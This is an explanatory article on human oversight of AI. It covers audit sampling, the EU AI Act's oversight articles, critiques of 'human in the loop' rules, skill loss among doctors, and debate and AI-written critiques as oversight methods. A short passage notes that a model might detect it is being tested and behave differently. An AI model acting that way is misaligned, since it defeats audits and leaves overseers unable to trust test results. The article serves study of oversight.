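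Case review can work when reviewers have information the system lacks, or when an answer is much easier to check than to produce. Green mentions one success in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that staff overrode many of a child welfare tool's errors.

### What an audit can miss

An auditor can pick 300 cases at random, wait for the outcomes and count the errors. If the error rate were 1 percent, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So if the auditor finds none, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 cases without an error.

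Regular audits can also reveal that a system is getting worse. Suppose a hospital checks 300 random cases a month and investigates whenever it finds eight or more errors. If the system's error rate were 1 percent, the hospital would have a false alarm about one month in 100. If the rate rose to 5 percent, the hospital would notice within a month about 98 percent of the time. In the heart-sound study, by contrast, most participants did not report that the AI had become less reliable, even when asked about changes.

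But an audit of 300 cases will probably miss rare but serious failures. If a system makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 cases, the sample has only a 3 percent chance of including one, yet a system that handles a million cases a year would make about 100. The audit is also too small to measure error rates reliably in small groups of patients. If 15 of the 300 patients have a particular condition and the auditor finds no errors among them, the error rate for that condition could still be as high as 18 percent. Overseers therefore need a separate reporting system for serious failures and larger samples from small groups.

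Some outcomes also arrive too late to audit the system in use. If it takes five years to learn whether a cancer has returned, an audit today can only test predictions made five years ago, by a system the developer has probably replaced.

A system may also behave differently when people check it. It might do better in a test because the test records are tidier than a hospital's usual ones. An AI model might detect signs that it is being tested and respond differently. In either case, 300 perfect test answers would set no limit on the error rate in ordinary use. Auditors can reduce the problem by choosing cases from ordinary use only after the system has answered them, so that nothing marks those cases out in advance. They can't do this before release, when there are no ordinary cases.

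Suppose monitoring shows that a diagnostic system's error rate has risen from 1 to 4 percent, but doctors working alone would err in 6 percent of cases. Switching the system off would increase errors, while going back to the previous version would reduce them. The power to stop a system is therefore much more useful to people who have a good alternative ready.

### What EU law requires

The European Union has written human oversight into its AI Act. The current text of the law, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, says that providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

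- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

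These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them for many high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the oversight rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second.

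Article 14 doesn't require a person to review every decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to require a person's involvement in each one. The paper argues that a supervisor who can step in may provide stronger protection. The arithmetic of case review supports this argument when the system is more accurate than the reviewer.

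But the law does little to discourage harmful overrides. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that the European Parliament wanted to add that people shouldn't interfere if doing so would increase risks or make the system perform worse, but the current text has no such clause. Neither article specifies how many errors overseers should catch or requires anyone to test whether they catch them.

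The provision on automation bias is also weak. It requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. For example, a hospital that gives a doctor 30 seconds per scan may cause more automation bias than the software company does.

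When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second person adds little protection if both tend to trust the machine on the same cases. EU or national law can waive this rule for the police and border control. Yet Green reports that London police using live facial recognition judged matches correct three times as often as they were.

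### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such rules can do harm:

1. People have good reasons to distrust some government algorithms.
2. Oversight rules permit these algorithms as long as a person can correct them.
3. People can't reliably correct them.
4. So the rules let agencies use flawed algorithms, and let them blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

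In one of Green's examples, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, in sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required judges to keep their discretion. It then upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any sentence, and that the court's worries remain if it can.

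Blame shifted in another case, after Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that the officers were at fault, but that the chief and the companies that supplied the system were more responsible.

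*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without showing that the person makes any difference. It notes that some legal rights apply only to fully automated decisions. An organization may therefore have an incentive to add a person who approves everything, since this could take those rights away from the people affected.

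Green would require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, and to provide evidence that any proposed oversight works. The agency could proceed only after public review and approval. He would allow mostly or fully automated decisions when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. When the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, he would have people decide without it.

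Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence without concluding that oversight rules are a mistake. Green defines human oversight as case review, in which a person exercises judgment when an algorithm makes a particular prediction. Laux distinguishes these overseers from auditors and appeal bodies, who step in after a decision. He agrees that overseers often fail because they lack skill or have bad incentives, and thinks institutions should plan for these failures.

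A company that hires its own auditor may get a lenient one who wants to be hired again. Laux suggests rotating auditors, though he admits that a new auditor will know less about the system. Like Green, he supports testing oversight before relying on it, but he warns that tests work better for some goals than others. An agency can count injuries more easily than it can measure fairness, because people may not agree on which results are fair.

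The AI Act's defenders can fairly add that the law doesn't rely on case review alone, because Article 14 is aimed especially at risks that remain after a provider has met the law's other requirements for high-risk systems. Green's argument still holds against any rule that accepts a bad system just because a person is present. It also holds when the objection is to a system's purpose. If a city shouldn't be tracking its residents' faces, a reviewer who corrects every false match only makes the tracking more effective.

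### Whether overseers lose their skills

Reviewing cases and taking over when a system fails both require people who can do the task themselves. But Gaube and colleagues point out that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland. The researchers measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma when working without AI, and compared the three months before the centers introduced an AI detection tool with the three months after.

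The doctors' adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 procedures) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or large.

According to the review, this was a short before-and-after comparison in one country, without random assignment. The season, a longer trend or a change in the patients could have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, likewise warns against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

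The patients' age and sex don't seem to explain why the odds of finding an adenoma fell after the tool arrived. A change in the patients' ages could have a large effect, because the odds were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over, according to HMP Global Learning Network. But the odds after the tool arrived were 0.73 times what they had been before in the raw figures, and 0.69 times in an analysis that included age and sex. Differences that the researchers didn't measure could still be responsible.

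Other evidence is mixed. The 2026 review found only this one study that directly tested whether doctors did worse without AI after getting used to it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal". It is also uncertain whether AI improves detection, the benefit that would have to justify any loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomized trials raised expectations of such an improvement, but that more recent studies of everyday practice have cast doubt on it.

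In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that evidence of skill loss is starting to appear in computer science as well as medicine. She also cites a US survey in which 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. These figures don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

Relying on AI may harm medical students more than experienced doctors. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes an article by the medical student Simar Bajaj and the surgeon Joseph Sakran. They argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason through a case may be able to relearn the skill, but one who never learned it may not be able to pick it up later. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses themselves and learn from the ones they missed. Now they can ask a chatbot for a nearly perfect list.

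Bajaj and Sakran suggest that trainees regularly handle cases without AI, much as the US aviation regulator recommends that pilots sometimes fly by hand. This could preserve trainees' habit of forming a first opinion and their ability to take over when the AI fails. It would also show how well each doctor does alone, which a hospital needs to know before deciding whether switching off a faulty system would help.

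The Polish study suggests that working without AI some of the time may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. The 19 doctors did an average of 34 procedures each without AI in the three months after the tool was introduced, and their detection rate was lower than before. If the AI caused the drop, doctors may need more practice than that, or feedback on what they missed. Recorded cases with known answers could provide feedback without putting patients at risk, though they can't teach someone to handle the instrument.

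Not every old skill is worth keeping. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that young doctors trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over the next 15 to 20 years, he says, the technology improved until many of those complications no longer required open surgery. But surgeons had to keep patients safe in the meantime, and a hospital can't assume that a better AI will arrive before the current one fails. An auditor who only compares predictions with recorded outcomes needs less clinical skill, but someone still has to recognize the disease when the record is unclear.

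### How a weaker judge might check a stronger system

An AI's work may be too long or difficult for even a skilled person to check directly. One approach is to break the work into pieces that a person can check and have other AI systems help find the pieces that matter.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which is right. Suppose one system gives a total for 1,000 numbers, and the judge has no time to repeat the sum. The second system disputes the total. The first must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the second picks the half whose subtotal it disputes. They keep halving the disputed part, and after at most 10 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has checked about 10 small additions and one entry instead of adding all 1,000 numbers.

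If the original total was wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong in every round, so an honest opponent can always trace the error to a number the judge can check. If the total was right, a dishonest opponent ends up disputing a number that anyone can confirm. Under these rules, a judge who could never do the whole task can still reach the right answer.

Most real questions are harder to break down. Whether a patient should have an operation depends on many uncertain facts, perhaps none of which settles it alone. An argument can also be wrong without either side being able to identify the faulty step. The judge may then choose the more persuasive system, and people are not good at telling persuasive explanations from correct ones. Debate also needs an opponent that notices the mistake, which is less likely if the two systems learned from similar data and tend to make the same errors.

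With AI-written critiques, a single AI looks for faults in another system's work, and a person checks the faults it reports. This should help whenever confirming a fault is easier than finding it.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested this with data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. They trained eight models to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies with one deliberate flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a certain blood pressure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without being told which had flaws. It could only enter patients' details and see the predictions.

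Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three failures involved the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The researchers wrote a short program to look for the three types of planted flaw, and it found all 24 flaws. Astra also had instructions to look for problems of those types, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would find a kind of flaw that nobody had thought of.

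Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed a test the researchers had set in advance. Most of the failures described something that was really in the model but too small to pass. The researchers found no sign of the reported problem in 164 cases, or 15 percent of the 1,089.

| | Flawed models (72 audits) | Sound models (24 audits) |
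|---|---|---|
| Problems listed per audit, on average | 10.0 | 17.3 |
| What the first problem listed turned out to be | The planted flaw in 68 audits | Passed the check in 6 audits; not found in the model in 11 |

A hospital that investigated only the first problem on each list would have caught almost every planted flaw. But in nearly half the audits of sound models, it would have investigated a problem that didn't exist. An overseer who couldn't test the reports would have had trouble telling dangerous models from safe ones, because the safe ones had longer lists.

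Liu and Yang recommend having a program check each reported problem against the model before a person reads it. The program doesn't have to be as capable as Astra, because it only has to enter the right patients into the model and check whether the predictions match Astra's description. It also doesn't have to wait for patient outcomes.

An accurate description of a model can still mislead doctors about patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the sound models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11 percent held up in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs of facts. A doctor who treated these relationships as medical discoveries would usually have been wrong.

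Checkable proofs can give more certainty. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right, no matter who or what found it. Mathematicians and programmers can write a proof in a formal language so that a simple program can check every step. A person can then rely on the result without understanding the proof or trusting the AI that wrote it.

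People still have to make sure that the proof covers what they want. An AI might prove that the software in a drug pump never delivers more than 10 milliliters an hour. But if nobody asked for a lower limit, the proof would not protect a child for whom 5 milliliters an hour would be fatal. There is no such proof that a particular patient has sepsis or that a prisoner will comply with parole. For predictions like these, people have to rely on outcomes and on evidence they can check.

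### What makes oversight real

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that overseers are effective only if they can change what happens, understand the situation, have self-control and want to do the job properly. An organization can use these conditions to check whether it has given its overseers a fair chance of being effective.

Overseers need information that the system's output doesn't contain, such as outcomes, a patient's history or the results of an independent test. They also need time to use it. Someone who reviews 400 cases in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, that person can check only 48 cases a day, so it makes more sense to choose those 48 carefully and check them properly than to glance at all 400.

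An overseer's competence has to match the task. A doctor reviewing diagnoses needs to be good at diagnosis, while an auditor needs to know how to choose a sample and what the results can't show. An overseer has authority if she can act on what she finds without risking her job. A nurse who is allowed to stop a system, but has to explain every delay to a manager with productivity targets, has much less authority than her job description gives her.

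An organization also needs evidence that its overseers improve the results. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests planting known errors among the outputs and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The test should also count how often they change correct outputs. Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors but also changes 95 of 950 correct outputs. At those rates, in 10,000 ordinary cases with 100 errors, she would fix 90 errors but spoil 990 correct outputs, despite her 90 percent catch rate.

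Monitoring needs a similar test, such as feeding faulty data to a copy of the system and timing how long staff take to notice and switch to the fallback. Records of real interventions provide better evidence. For example, a hospital that restricted a sepsis score after an audit can check whether doctors then missed fewer cases.
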